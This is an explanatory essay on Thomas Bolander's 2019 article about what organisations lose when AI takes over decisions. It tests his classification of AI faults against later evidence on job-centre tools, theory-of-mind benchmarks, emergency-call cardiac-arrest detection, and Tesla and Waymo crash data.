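# Thomas Bolander's paper "What do we lose when machines take the decisions?"

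## What the paper argues and how it came about

*What do we lose when machines take the decisions?* is a peer-reviewed article by Thomas Bolander, published in the *Journal of Management and Governance* in December 2019. It is about how replacing people with artificial intelligence (AI) affects the quality of an organisation's decisions. Bolander is professor of logic and AI at the Technical University of Denmark. His research aims to give machines a Theory of Mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. The article contains no mathematics, reports no large experiment and requires no technical background. Bolander explains how the technology works, sorts its weaknesses by where in a decision they arise, and bases his advice on this classification.

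### Origin and scope

Bolander had presented the same ideas on 12 September 2019, in a talk at the conference of AIDEA, the Italian academy of business administration. His slides, titled *What do we lose when machines take the decisions?*, already contain the three-part classification at the centre of the article. They also apply all three parts to a Danish government plan, which the article does not do.

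The slides spell the title correctly, but the journal first printed the article as Bolander's *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?* (2019). In March 2020 it issued a correction that changed "loose" to "lose" throughout. Both spellings still circulate and refer to the same article. A companion paper, Bolander's *Human vs machine intelligence* (2019), shares much of the text, often word for word, but focuses on which human skills will remain in demand and covers trust at greater length.

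Bolander uses "loss" to mean only a loss in the quality of decisions. He leaves money aside, and grants that automation can save a good deal of it. He does not oppose the use of AI, which can assess far more possible decisions than any person, and much faster. He worries about organisations that fully automate a decision before the technology is ready for it, perhaps without knowing what they are giving up.

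### Symbolic and connectionist AI

Many of the weaknesses Bolander lists stem from how a system acquires its knowledge, so he begins with the two traditions that have divided the field since the 1960s. Symbolic AI reasons with explicit rules and representations that people can read and change. Connectionist AI uses artificial neural networks, which learn an implicit model from data. He compares the first to predicting where a projectile will land by calculating its path from the laws of mechanics and aerodynamics, and the second to observing many throws and learning to guess well.

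Bolander's main example of symbolic AI is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. It had a few strict rules, a precisely stated goal and the speed to compute 200 million moves a second. If such a program keeps making a bad move in some position, an engineer can find the reason in the code and correct it. But these programs are narrow. A chess computer cannot even play tic-tac-toe, as Bolander remarks in the companion paper, and symbolic systems do not normally learn from experience.

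Bolander's example of connectionist AI is Instagram's nudity filter. The network learned from a very large set of pictures that people had labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Nobody gave it a definition of unacceptable nudity, and Bolander thinks nobody could write one that was precise enough. In 2015 the filter blocked a photograph of a simnel cake, an Easter cake with marzipan balls on top, as nudity. Engineers could not look up the reason, because the decision depended on millions of numerical weights acting together, and they could not simply add a rule about cakes. They could only train the network on more labelled pictures, with no guarantee that this would work. The companion paper applies the same point to a bank that changes its principles for granting credit. The network contains no explicit principle to adjust, so the bank would have to score a new set of customers by hand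 and train the network again from the start.

The article shows two pictures that the filter wrongly blocked, but Bolander gives no error rate, so readers can't tell how often it erred. The cake example shows why such an error is hard to trace and repair. From this he infers that the more flexible and easily trained a system is, the less anyone can guarantee how it will behave. He calls this trade-off unavoidable.

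### The argument

The reasoning runs in five steps.

1. People and machines differ in kind. Their strengths are so unlike that no single scale of intelligence ranks them, a view that goes by the name of human-machine dualism in the article.
2. A decision, whoever makes it, has an input, some processing of that input (the "algorithm") and an output. If a machine decides differently from a person, the difference must come from one of these.
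3. Current AI has typical faults at each stage.
4. An organisation that automates a decision takes on these faults, sometimes without noticing.
5. Organisations should therefore automate selectively, and research should go into reducing the faults.

The second step is close to true by definition. It works well as a checklist, but it doesn't show that a difference is a loss, since a machine could just as well receive better data than a person or process them more consistently. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third step, which Bolander supports with examples rather than measurements. He also doesn't list the corresponding human faults, although medical experts contradict themselves in one of his own examples.

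### The faults, stage by stage

The simplest input problem is the *missing data point*, a kind of situation that the training data do not cover. If a network has seen too few pictures of cats and dogs, the first test will reveal the shortage. Gaps that nobody suspects are worse. Bolander's example is a car autopilot that mistook the side of a truck for a road sign, probably because its developers had not trained it on trucks turning across the road. A developer can define everything that may occur in chess, but no one can do so for traffic.

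Data with a *missing data dimension* include the cases but lack some relevant information about each one. For example, a program that diagnoses skin diseases from photographs lacks the information a dermatologist gets by touching the skin and asking the patient questions. People easily overlook such gaps because they do not always know what information they rely on. Bolander makes a similar point about GPT-2, a 2019 language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text). Its training data contained words but not the things they refer to.

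The data may also contain *errors or bias*. When the Danish company LEO Innovation Lab tried to train a network to recognise psoriasis, it found that the experts labelling the pictures disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier labels for the same picture. A network learns such errors too. Bolander's example of bias is a program that predicted whether offenders would commit new crimes. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that it overrated the risk for black people and underrated it for white people. Bolander thinks the most likely cause is racial bias in the historical data.

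At the algorithm stage the first fault is *oversimplification*, where the program disregards context or detail that matters. Bolander showed a neural network a picture of a road sign on a gantry above a motorway, and its top answer was a semi-trailer truck, with "road sign" ranked as less likely. A person would know that trucks are seldom suspended above a road. But a network has to disregard much of the context to learn anything general, such as how to recognise the same cat against different backgrounds.

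This leads to a dilemma about how much data to give a machine. Data with too few dimensions leave out what matters, but adding dimensions requires a larger model with more adjustable parameters, and therefore more training data, which for human behaviour can never exceed the number of people on record. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person allow about a million different profiles (2 to the power of 20), and thirty allow more than a billion, in a country of about six million people. A network does not need an example of every profile, since it generalises from one to another, but the more facts it receives, the fewer past cases closely resemble any given person. The usual solution is to drop some of the facts, but Bolander points out in his slides that a fair assessment of a person requires detailed data with their context intact.

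A film-forecasting project shows how hard it can be to tell which side of the dilemma applies. In 2017 Nordisk Film, the leading cinema chain in Denmark and Norway, worked with the IT University of Copenhagen on a deep neural network that would sort films into nine classes by ticket sales. The inputs included genre, budget, cast, reviews, marketing, advance orders, social media posts and the weather. The company's own experts remained far better at forecasting sales. Bolander attributes this to a missing dimension, since the experts could watch the film and judge its quality and audience, and the network could not. That is plausible, but the slide on the project is headed "Too much or too little data?", and the other side of the dilemma fits too. The network may have had too few films to learn from for so many inputs, because a limited number reach cinemas each year. Bolander reports neither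 the number of films nor the size of the errors, so the project doesn't show which explanation is right.

*Missing dimensions in the model* are things a program cannot represent, whatever data it receives. Bolander is most concerned with Theory of Mind. A family doctor explaining a diagnosis has to judge what the patient already knows. Managers assessing staff have to understand how employees see their work and what they want from it, and Bolander concludes that a system without any Theory of Mind cannot take such decisions.

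The last algorithm problem is *treating a correlation as a cause*. The company Lenddo rated borrowers by how they used their phones, and its program found that people with well-charged batteries tended to be more creditworthy. Bolander compares this with the well-known correlation of 0.99 between the divorce rate in Maine and American margarine consumption from 2000 to 2009. People know enough about the world to find a causal link there absurd, but a learning program has only the figures. The two cases differ, however. The margarine correlation is presumably an accident, and anyone who relied on it would sooner or later predict badly. The battery correlation may well persist, since careless charging could go with a taste for risk, and a lender might profit from it. Better statistics would not resolve Bolander's objection in that case, which is that it may be unfair to refuse someone a loan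 for being bad at charging a phone.

Output problems concern the form of the answer. Many systems give a *bare classification*, often just yes or no, with *no explanation* and *no dialogue* about the reasons. A person may reasonably ask why a job centre is sending them on a course, even if the choice is right, and Bolander devotes a good part of the article to what an explanation would require. There may also be *missing categories*, because the designer of a neural network has to define every output class in advance. An employee or customer who fits none of the classes can never be classified correctly.

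Bolander first recommends reflecting carefully on what to use AI for and whether it is good enough for full automation. Where it is not, partial automation may be possible, with a machine advising and a person deciding. He considers automation not yet viable for some tasks, including many in which social or linguistic intelligence is crucial. He also says that any use of AI must not lower quality on any parameter or reduce transparency, fairness or explainability. His second recommendation is to invest heavily in research on AI's most serious weaknesses, above all poor explainability and the lack of social and linguistic intelligence. He expects this to take a long time, and would start by combining symbolic methods for planning, logic and Theory of Mind with connectionist methods for perception and learning.

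### The job-centre plan

The Danish government published a national AI strategy in March 2019. A fact sheet from the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs explains that the public sector had little experience with AI, so the strategy announced trials, or "signature projects". These covered health, social services, employment and case processing. One project was meant to shorten periods of unemployment. An algorithm would find patterns in historical data on successful efforts, and caseworkers would use these patterns to choose the right help for each person.

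In his slides, Bolander examines this plan at each of the three stages. At the input, the data would lack things that a caseworker normally learns by talking to the person. The algorithm would find patterns, not causes, and could not reason about the purpose of the help or the possible ways to achieve it. The output would be a decision with no explanation or dialogue. In the article, Bolander also warns of oversimplification. To find any pattern at all, the developers might have to remove so much context that the pattern no longer held for the individual.

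The project went ahead. *Målrettede beskæftigelsesindsatser til ledige borgere* ("Targeted employment efforts for unemployed citizens"), a description by KL, the association of Danish municipalities, lists Odense as the project's owner, Copenhagen as a partner, and 7.2 million kroner in funding. The project was to run from early 2020 to mid-2022, though *Status på signaturprojekterne 2022* (2023), a report by Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish digital government agency, gives the end date as the end of 2022. The caseworker would still make the recommendation, after talking with the unemployed person.

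*Bilag 1. Oversigt over signaturprojekterne*, a later overview of the trials, reports that the tool matched each person with formerly unemployed people of similar education and work experience, then drew three suggestions from the offers those people had received. It also reports that the tool was judged after the pilot to have too little statistical certainty and too little practical value, and that it never went into regular use.

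The trade publication DK Nyt, drawing on the newspaper *Fyens Stiftstidende*, describes what is evidently the same tool. It calls the tool Omas and says it was intended for 40 job advisers in Odense. Gorm Hjelm Andersen, a head of department there, said the recommendations had become too skewed to make sense. If an unemployed economics graduate had worked in a warehouse as a student, the algorithm could give too much weight to that job.

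Bolander's forecast about the input and the algorithm held up well. Education and work history are weak evidence of what a person wants, and anyone who had talked to the economist would have known to disregard the student job. The tool also based its matches on what similar people had been offered, which is a weaker basis than what had helped them. His complaint about the output fits less well, because the tool gave suggestions to a caseworker who could still discuss them with the person concerned. He recommends this kind of partial automation where full automation is premature, but it did not save the project. A human decision-maker can ignore poor advice, but then the advice is of little use. This was one pilot, without published accuracy figures, and a better-designed tool might have done better.

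The law was a separate obstacle, which Bolander's three stages do not cover. According to DK Nyt, the data protection authority had questioned whether employment law allowed the project at all, and Omas would have closed even with good results. According to *Bilag 1. Oversigt over signaturprojekterne*, a sister project on short-term unemployment ended early, partly because the authority decided in June 2022 that such tools amounted to profiling, which municipalities had no specific legal authority to do in employment services. Projects outside job centres had similar problems. Of 40 signature projects, six were in operation when Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekter* (2024) appeared, typically in administrative or technical work that did not affect citizens' rights. The most common difficulty was with data, followed by legal uncertainty.

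A new Danish employment law has since given municipalities authority to use AI for decision support, according to KL, and an order of 20 January 2026 regulates how they may process personal data with it. In August 2026 the parliamentary ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand) cited that order in *Odense Kommunes voicebot og andre AI-projekter* and asked Odense for a fuller account of any AI projects in its employment services. The ombudsman also asked whether the municipality knows what criteria and patterns lie behind the results of systems that learn from data.

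## Where machines outperform people and where they do not

Bolander's rule of thumb, which he calls "rather robust", is that AI is easiest to build for well-defined, clearly delimited problems. Chess fits this description best, which is why Deep Blue could win so early. Traffic has many more rules than chess, and nobody can state them all formally. The rules of small talk are vaguer still, and he ranks it as the hardest of the three for a machine. He notes that IKEA, Scandinavian Airlines and Deutsche Post were among the companies that put chatbots on their websites in the early 2010s, and that much of this technology had since gone out of use.

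Most people find it easier to chat for a few minutes than to drive safely through central Rome on a Friday afternoon, and easier to do that than to become world chess champion. For machines the order is reversed. Bolander draws this as two axes of difficulty pointing in opposite directions. He takes the figure as support for human-machine dualism, and so doubts the common view that computers are bound to surpass us sooner or later. People think flexibly and abstractly and can cope with a vague problem, though their solutions may also be vague, whereas machines need a clear problem and then give a precise answer.

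The figure is memorable, but it mixes levels of skill. Very few people can play chess at world-champion level, while nearly everyone can manage a few minutes of small talk. But most people can learn to play chess badly in an afternoon, and very few can talk well enough to hold a theatre audience's attention. If the figure compared tasks at the same level of skill, they would be much less neatly separated on the human axis.

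### Watson and the crocodile

The article's main illustration of dualism is Watson, the IBM system that beat the best human players of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. According to Bolander, Watson won because it held 200 million pages of text in memory and could read through most of them in a second, not because it understood the questions better. If one page gave the answer in a difficult sentence, Watson would probably miss it but find the answer stated plainly on another page. In his slides *Artificial intelligence*, from two years earlier, Bolander (2017) noted that Watson struggled most with short questions with few linguistic cues.

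Bolander explains the general idea behind the example in the companion paper, where he roughly divides problem solving into extracting information from data and processing data quickly. People are better at extracting information and computers are better at processing data quickly, but enough speed can often make up for poor extraction. So a machine may beat people at a task without solving it the way they do. Bolander goes further and says that we therefore can't infer anything about the relative intelligence of people and machines from such a victory.

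Watson's speed did not help it with questions nobody had considered before, because it could only search its library for answers. Bolander takes an example from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who asks whether a crocodile can run a steeplechase. A person who has never heard the question pictures the crocodile's short legs and the high barrier, and answers no.

### The GPT-2 test

Bolander also tested a newer kind of system, the public version of GPT-2, by giving it the beginning of his own section on missing data dimensions and asking it to continue. The first paragraph it produced was grammatical and roughly on topic, and included a warning that algorithms can make mistakes no human would expect. The second changed the subject to lasers and ended with a garbled *Star Wars* battle.

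Bolander first blames the training data. GPT-2 learned from text alone, which he compares to learning Japanese from transcripts of conversations without ever being told what a word means. A student might learn to form correct sentences, and even fool Japanese speakers for a moment, but could not work out how to convey a particular message. He argues that a program must also reason about what it intends to convey and take the reader's point of view to do that, and that GPT-2 had no explicit representation of intentions or other agents.

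Bolander thought that adding pictures, video or robot sensors, the obvious remedy, would make the learning problem even harder. GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion adjustable parameters, and its developers had trained it for several weeks on 8 million web pages, at an estimated cost of $50,000. More kinds of data would "most likely" put the necessary data, model size and computing power out of reach, at least with the techniques of the time. He wrote that computers will forever be better than people at complex board games, but he called it only "conceivable" that people will forever be better at language, which grew out of human culture, brains and bodies.

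The test was a single sample, which Bolander used as an illustration, and it could not show why GPT-2 failed to stay coherent. The reason may have been that the model had never seen a laser, that it had no message to convey, or that it was too small.

### Conversation and diagnosis since 2019

Later systems have largely separated them. The first ChatGPT, released in 2022, ran on a model trained on text and could stay on a subject for pages, so a lack of pictures was not the main reason for the *Star Wars* passage. OpenAI's GPT-4 could take pictures as input in 2023. Bolander's forecast remains literally correct because he limited it to current techniques, but the obstacle he described was largely one of scale, and companies overcame it by spending far more. In an interview published in March 2024 by DTU, the Technical University of Denmark, he acknowledged that AI would probably not be as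 advanced without the resources that companies such as OpenAI and Google had put into it.

Small talk now belongs in a different place in Bolander's figure. In the companion paper, he describes a teaching chatbot at Georgia Tech that could tell a student that an essay had no word limit and that it was important to explain the design in enough detail. When the student asked what kind of design it meant, the chatbot had to pass the question to a human. Chatbots now routinely explain phrases from their own previous answers.

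Medical diagnosis is a harder test because the doctor has to find the missing information. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

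These large differences count against the idea that machines need all the relevant facts laid out for them beforehand. But a simulated case is simpler than a real consultation, since its answers come from a prepared record and there is no patient to touch. The family doctor in Bolander's example must also explain the diagnosis to the patient, and accuracy scores do not measure that.

### Theory of Mind in language models

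Bolander states that Theory of Mind has not emerged from neural networks, although one could have hoped it would once they were large enough. He says programmers would have to build it in.

Psychologists usually test for theory of mind with a false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, one has to keep track of what she believes as well as where the marble is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes two well-known and conflicting results. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University had an assistant write forty new tasks of this kind, so that no model could have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks that removed the false belief. In one story a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate",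 but the bag is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. GPT-3.5 often answered as if the change had not been made.

Newer models do much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude, running Claude both with and without written reasoning before its answer. A model earned full marks only if its answer and its reasons were both right. All the models scored full marks on the Sally-Anne task. On the harder version, about what one character thinks another believes, only Grok-3-mini fell short of full marks, scoring 0.67 out of 1. The models made no errors on stories about lies, jokes, white lies, pretence and misunderstanding, and a few on stories about sarcasm and double bluffs.

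The researchers then wrote fourteen altered tasks, two for each of seven kinds of change, because Ullman's published examples might have been in the training data. On five of the seven kinds, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with written reasoning and 7 without it. No model got full marks on the other two kinds. GPT-5 got half marks on the stories with transparent containers, and no model got any marks on stories like the following one. Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest, but the flower is in plain view, so Adu would see it on coming home.

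De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the scene. Their suggestion is very close to what Bolander said about the crocodile, and it may be the best evidence for his view that something is still missing. But it doesn't show that images are what is missing, since GPT-5 and Claude can both process pictures. The researchers also used only two stories of each kind and did not try them on people, who might sometimes answer "the chest" too. They interpret the overall improvement cautiously, saying that reasoning models find the right answer more reliably but have not necessarily gained a new way of thinking about minds.

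A larger study is less favourable to the machines. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, asked six models 5,794 multiple-choice questions about conversations in which a character changes their mind. Alex, for example, assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The models averaged 63.9% on what a character believes after such a change, but only 27.7% on what the character believed before it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Two small models scored 12.1% and 15.6% on the earlier beliefs. Scores that far below chance suggest that these models regularly chose a particular wrong answer, probably the newer belief.

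People who explain things or manage others need this kind of memory, since it is hard to correct a misunderstanding without remembering what it was. The best of the six models scored 40.9% on earlier beliefs, but Nguyen and colleagues had no human scores for comparison. The six, which included GPT-4o-mini and several from the LLaMA family, were all well behind the leading systems of 2026, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

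Together, the studies refute Bolander's claim that programmers would have to build the ability in. Nobody programmed false-belief reasoning into these networks, but they learned enough of it in training to pass tests designed for children. His practical warning about decisions such as staff appraisals is harder to dismiss, because a model's score on short stories is weak evidence of how well it would understand a real employee over months.

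### Tasks with answers that can be checked

The automation of small talk counts against the rule of thumb, because small talk is about as poorly defined as a task can be. Instagram's nudity filter also counts against it, because the filter learned its task without a definition. The rule of thumb fits symbolic AI, where someone has to write the rules down. A neural network doesn't need a definition if it has plenty of examples or a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

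The second condition now seems to explain more. Mathematics is full of open-ended problems, but a finished proof can be checked line by line. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The three it withdrew had a sign error. The Xena Project (2026) reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. No one could have written down in advance how to find these proofs, so in that sense the work was not well-defined.

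There is no such check when judging a research proposal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is hard to distinguish from chance. Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test that November and found two of them near chance and one below it, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. The 77% estimate for humans shows that experts also disagree a good deal, so part of the difficulty lies in the question itself.

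An organisation could therefore keep a revised version of Bolander's rule and ask whether anyone can tell, quickly and at little expense, that an answer is wrong. Diagnosis on recorded cases is a promising task for machines by that standard, but choosing help for an unemployed person is not, because nobody learns how the other options would have turned out.

### Comparing unlike methods

Bolander used Watson to argue that the intelligence of machines and people cannot be compared when their methods differ. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) offers a test of this argument by examining how language models solve false-belief tasks. The researchers studied the internal workings of two small open models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. For each attention head (a component that moves information between words), they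 took its output while the model processed one story, inserted it while the model processed another, and checked whether the answer changed.

One group of heads detected when a belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The first group also detected when a photograph was outdated, and when a copied variable in a computer program kept its old value after the original changed. The researchers could use the signal from the photograph stories to change the model's answers about beliefs. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs or maps.

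The model solves the task differently from people, as Bolander would have expected. But its method works on material as different as people and program code, whereas Watson's depended on someone having already written the answer down. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have some machinery specific to beliefs, but their findings show that a method unlike a human's can still apply broadly.

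The results of decisions can be compared whatever method produced them. Patients can compare two doctors' records without knowing how either thinks. The method matters because it helps to predict where a system will fail outside the test, and an unfamiliar method is a good reason to test more widely. The argument from dualism also has a gap. Even if no single scale exists, a machine that was better than people at every task would still rank above them. People and machines are therefore impossible to rank only while each is better at something, which can change.

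According to a podcast description by IDA, the Danish engineers' association, Kosinski holds that large language models amount to artificial general intelligence. In 2019 Bolander could reply that chess, driving and conversation each needed a separately built program. That reply no longer works for most tasks done in text, but results like those on research proposals suggest that the models' abilities are still very uneven.

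### Physical tasks and Bolander's later views

In 2017, Bolander expected, "with reservations", that a revolution in more human-like AI was still far off. In the March 2024 interview with DTU, he said that few people would have foreseen anything like ChatGPT ten years earlier, that the technology had by no means reached its limit, and that nobody really knew its limitations. He expected significant further development of computers that act as personal assistants and interact with people on human terms. This is a considerable change from his earlier ranking of small talk as harder for a machine than driving.

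He remained cautious about robots. He said in the interview that a household robot might be only a matter of time, but that it was hard to say whether that meant five, ten or twenty years. Amazon's warehouse robots work well in a limited area, while a robot in a home has to understand people and follow their norms. Bolander (2026) returned to the subject in May in *Humanoide robotter* ("Humanoid robots"), writing that development had accelerated in recent years and mentioning a humanoid robot that had just completed a half-marathon in China. He still considered it very difficult to build a robot that can move around our world flexibly and robustly.

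In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (December 2026) described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots had yet faced, and one they were only beginning to master. Bolander's figure still holds here, since a child can fold a towel and few adults can run a half-marathon. His rule fits less well, because the goal is very clear and anyone can see whether the towel is folded. The task is probably hard because cloth can crumple in endless ways, and because the web, which supplied language models with so much text, contains no comparable record of what hands feel and do.

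## When a decision may be handed to a machine

A machine that does a task well in tests may still do harm once an organisation relies on it. Bolander proposes two principles for deciding when to hand a task to a machine, and calls this standard "rather demanding, but still reasonable".

1. When AI takes over all or part of a task, the quality of the work must be at least as high as before on all parameters.
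2. AI must always enhance transparency, fairness and explainability, and never diminish them.

The first principle compares AI with whatever it replaces, so a machine can satisfy it despite making many mistakes, as long as people made at least as many. But the principle rules out trade-offs, so a large gain in speed cannot make up for a small loss in accuracy. Most changes make something worse, and since Bolander doesn't list the parameters, a critic can always name another.

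The second principle underlies his remark that a driverless car isn't necessarily better than a human driver just because it has fewer crashes. If nobody could make sense of its crashes or explain why they happened, he would count that as a significant loss of transparency and explainability.

### The cardiac-arrest detector

Bolander's example of AI used well does not meet the first principle. The Danish company Corti developed a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the dispatcher of a possible cardiac arrest. He grants that it gives many false alarms and misses some arrests, but he says that overall more arrests are detected, with only a few more ambulance trips. He also sees no loss of explainability, because nobody expects a dispatcher to say exactly what in a caller's voice made them suspect an arrest.

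Bolander cites *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, by Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019). They ran the program on recordings of 108,607 calls made to Copenhagen's emergency medical service in 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest, and compared it with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of arrests caught) | 72.5% | 84.1% |
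| Specificity (share of other calls left alone) | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 33.0% | 20.9% |
| Median time to recognition | 54 seconds | 44 seconds |

The loss of specificity is a smaller percentage than the gain in cardiac arrests found, but it applies to far more calls. Finding an extra 11.6% of the 918 arrests means finding about 106 more. An extra 1.5% of the other 107,689 calls is about 1,600 more false alarms, or some 15 for each additional arrest found.

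The program was therefore better on two measures and worse on two. Most people would probably accept this trade-off, since a missed cardiac arrest can kill and a false alarm usually wastes an ambulance trip. Bolander accepts it too, but doing so means weighing a gain against a loss, which his principle does not allow. He could reply that ambulance trips are a financial matter, and he does not take money into account. But an ambulance on its way to a false alarm can't go to anyone else, so false alarms also affect the quality of the service.

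Bolander presents the case as one in which an AI system and a human expert together do better than the human alone. But the 2019 study compared the program alone with dispatchers alone, and none of the dispatchers saw an alert.

### What dispatchers did with the alerts

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) was the first test of the combination. From September 2018 to the end of 2019, the same program monitored live calls in Copenhagen. It flagged a possible arrest in 5,242 calls, and the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw each alert. They then used the national cardiac-arrest register to remove the false alarms, made some other exclusions, and analysed the remaining 654 calls.

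Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%). Those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%), a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.15). The alerts didn't make recognition faster, and both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average. Dispatchers began instructing the caller in resuscitation in 64.8% of calls with an alert and 61.9% without, also not a significant difference.

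These results don't prove that alerts are useless. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. The figure was so high partly because the trial included only calls that the program had flagged, and dispatchers can often recognise the arrests that a program detects. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all 1,110 arrests in the calls that the program processed. As Blomberg and colleagues point out, dispatchers may also have learned from earlier alerts and applied what they learned to calls without them.

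Even so, dispatchers missed 22 arrests after an alert appeared on their screens. They were free to ignore the alerts, and had some reason to, because 2,122 of the 2,581 assigned to that group were false. In *Optimization of Dispatcher Assisted (DA)-recognition of OHCA*, a draft review for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, Malta Hansen, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues (2023) also thought that false alarms were the main problem. They found no other randomised trial among 60 papers on how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest.

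If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens. So Bolander was about right on the number of extra ambulances. But the benefit depended on dispatchers obeying alerts that were usually wrong.

The trial does not clearly show that people with AI do better than either alone. Over all the calls it processed, the program had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers (85.0% against 77.5%) but lower specificity (97.4% against 99.6%). An ideal team would have combined the two strengths, but the alerts produced no measurable gain in recognition. According to Blomberg and colleagues, the few earlier randomised trials of AI in clinical practice had also found negative or insignificant results, including one on monitoring the baby's heart rate during labour. This was the state of the evidence in 2021, and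 dispatchers might well trust a more precise detector more.

### The Tesla crashes

Bolander feared the opposite danger, that dispatchers would come to trust the program blindly and stop thinking for themselves. His evidence was two fatal crashes of Tesla cars whose drivers had switched on Autopilot, a system that steers and keeps speed while the driver watches the road. He says both drivers trusted it so much that they took their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road.

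Bolander dates the first crash to June 2016, but it happened on 7 May, near Williston in Florida. The fullest account is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was travelling at 74 miles an hour when a truck turned across its path. Bolander attributes the crash to the car's system misclassifying the truck as a road sign, but the investigators found no record that the system had detected the truck.

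This gap had also been suspected before the crash, although Bolander uses the crash to illustrate one that nobody had suspected. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise crossing traffic. The US road-safety regulator asked a dozen makers of automated systems, and none reported having designed automatic brakes for such collisions in cars up to the 2016 model year. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering function only on roads with entry and exit ramps, but the car allowed it on this road, which had ordinary junctions.

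The evidence supports Bolander's claim that the driver trusted Autopilot too much. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the journey and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to ten seconds, but the Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. The NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage for so long.

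Tesla then shortened the time a driver could keep their hands off the wheel, and made the steering function switch off after three warnings. Drivers could still use it on any road with adequate lane markings. On 1 March 2019 a Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida, drove into the side of another crossing truck. Autopilot had been on for only about ten seconds, according to The Washington Post's *Tesla Model 3 Autopilot was active before deadly collision, federal investigators say* (2019), and the driver had apparently not steered for the last eight, according to Levin's *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (2019). The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way, the car driver's overreliance on Autopilot and Tesla's design. It also faults the regulator for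 having no way to check whether manufacturers limited such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

Bolander blames the drivers' faith in Autopilot and the gap in its training, but he doesn't mention the design that let them stop watching. The design matters because Autopilot was partial automation, which he recommends where full automation is premature. The NTSB cites research showing that people are bad at monitoring automated systems. A driver whose car has steered well for half an hour has little reason to keep watching, just as a dispatcher who has seen four false alerts out of five has little reason to act on the next. Keeping a person in charge therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and an organisation has to test the person and the machine together.

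### Driverless cars and the average crash rate

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without drivers, so driver inattention is not the problem. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo itself reports a larger reduction, with 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the cars covered 271 million miles and that the advantage was largest for pedestrians and cyclists.

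Any such comparison depends on which human drivers and roads the researchers choose, and the cars' advantage may vary from place to place. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) treats Austin as an exception. But in two separate counts, the cars crashed much less often than people.

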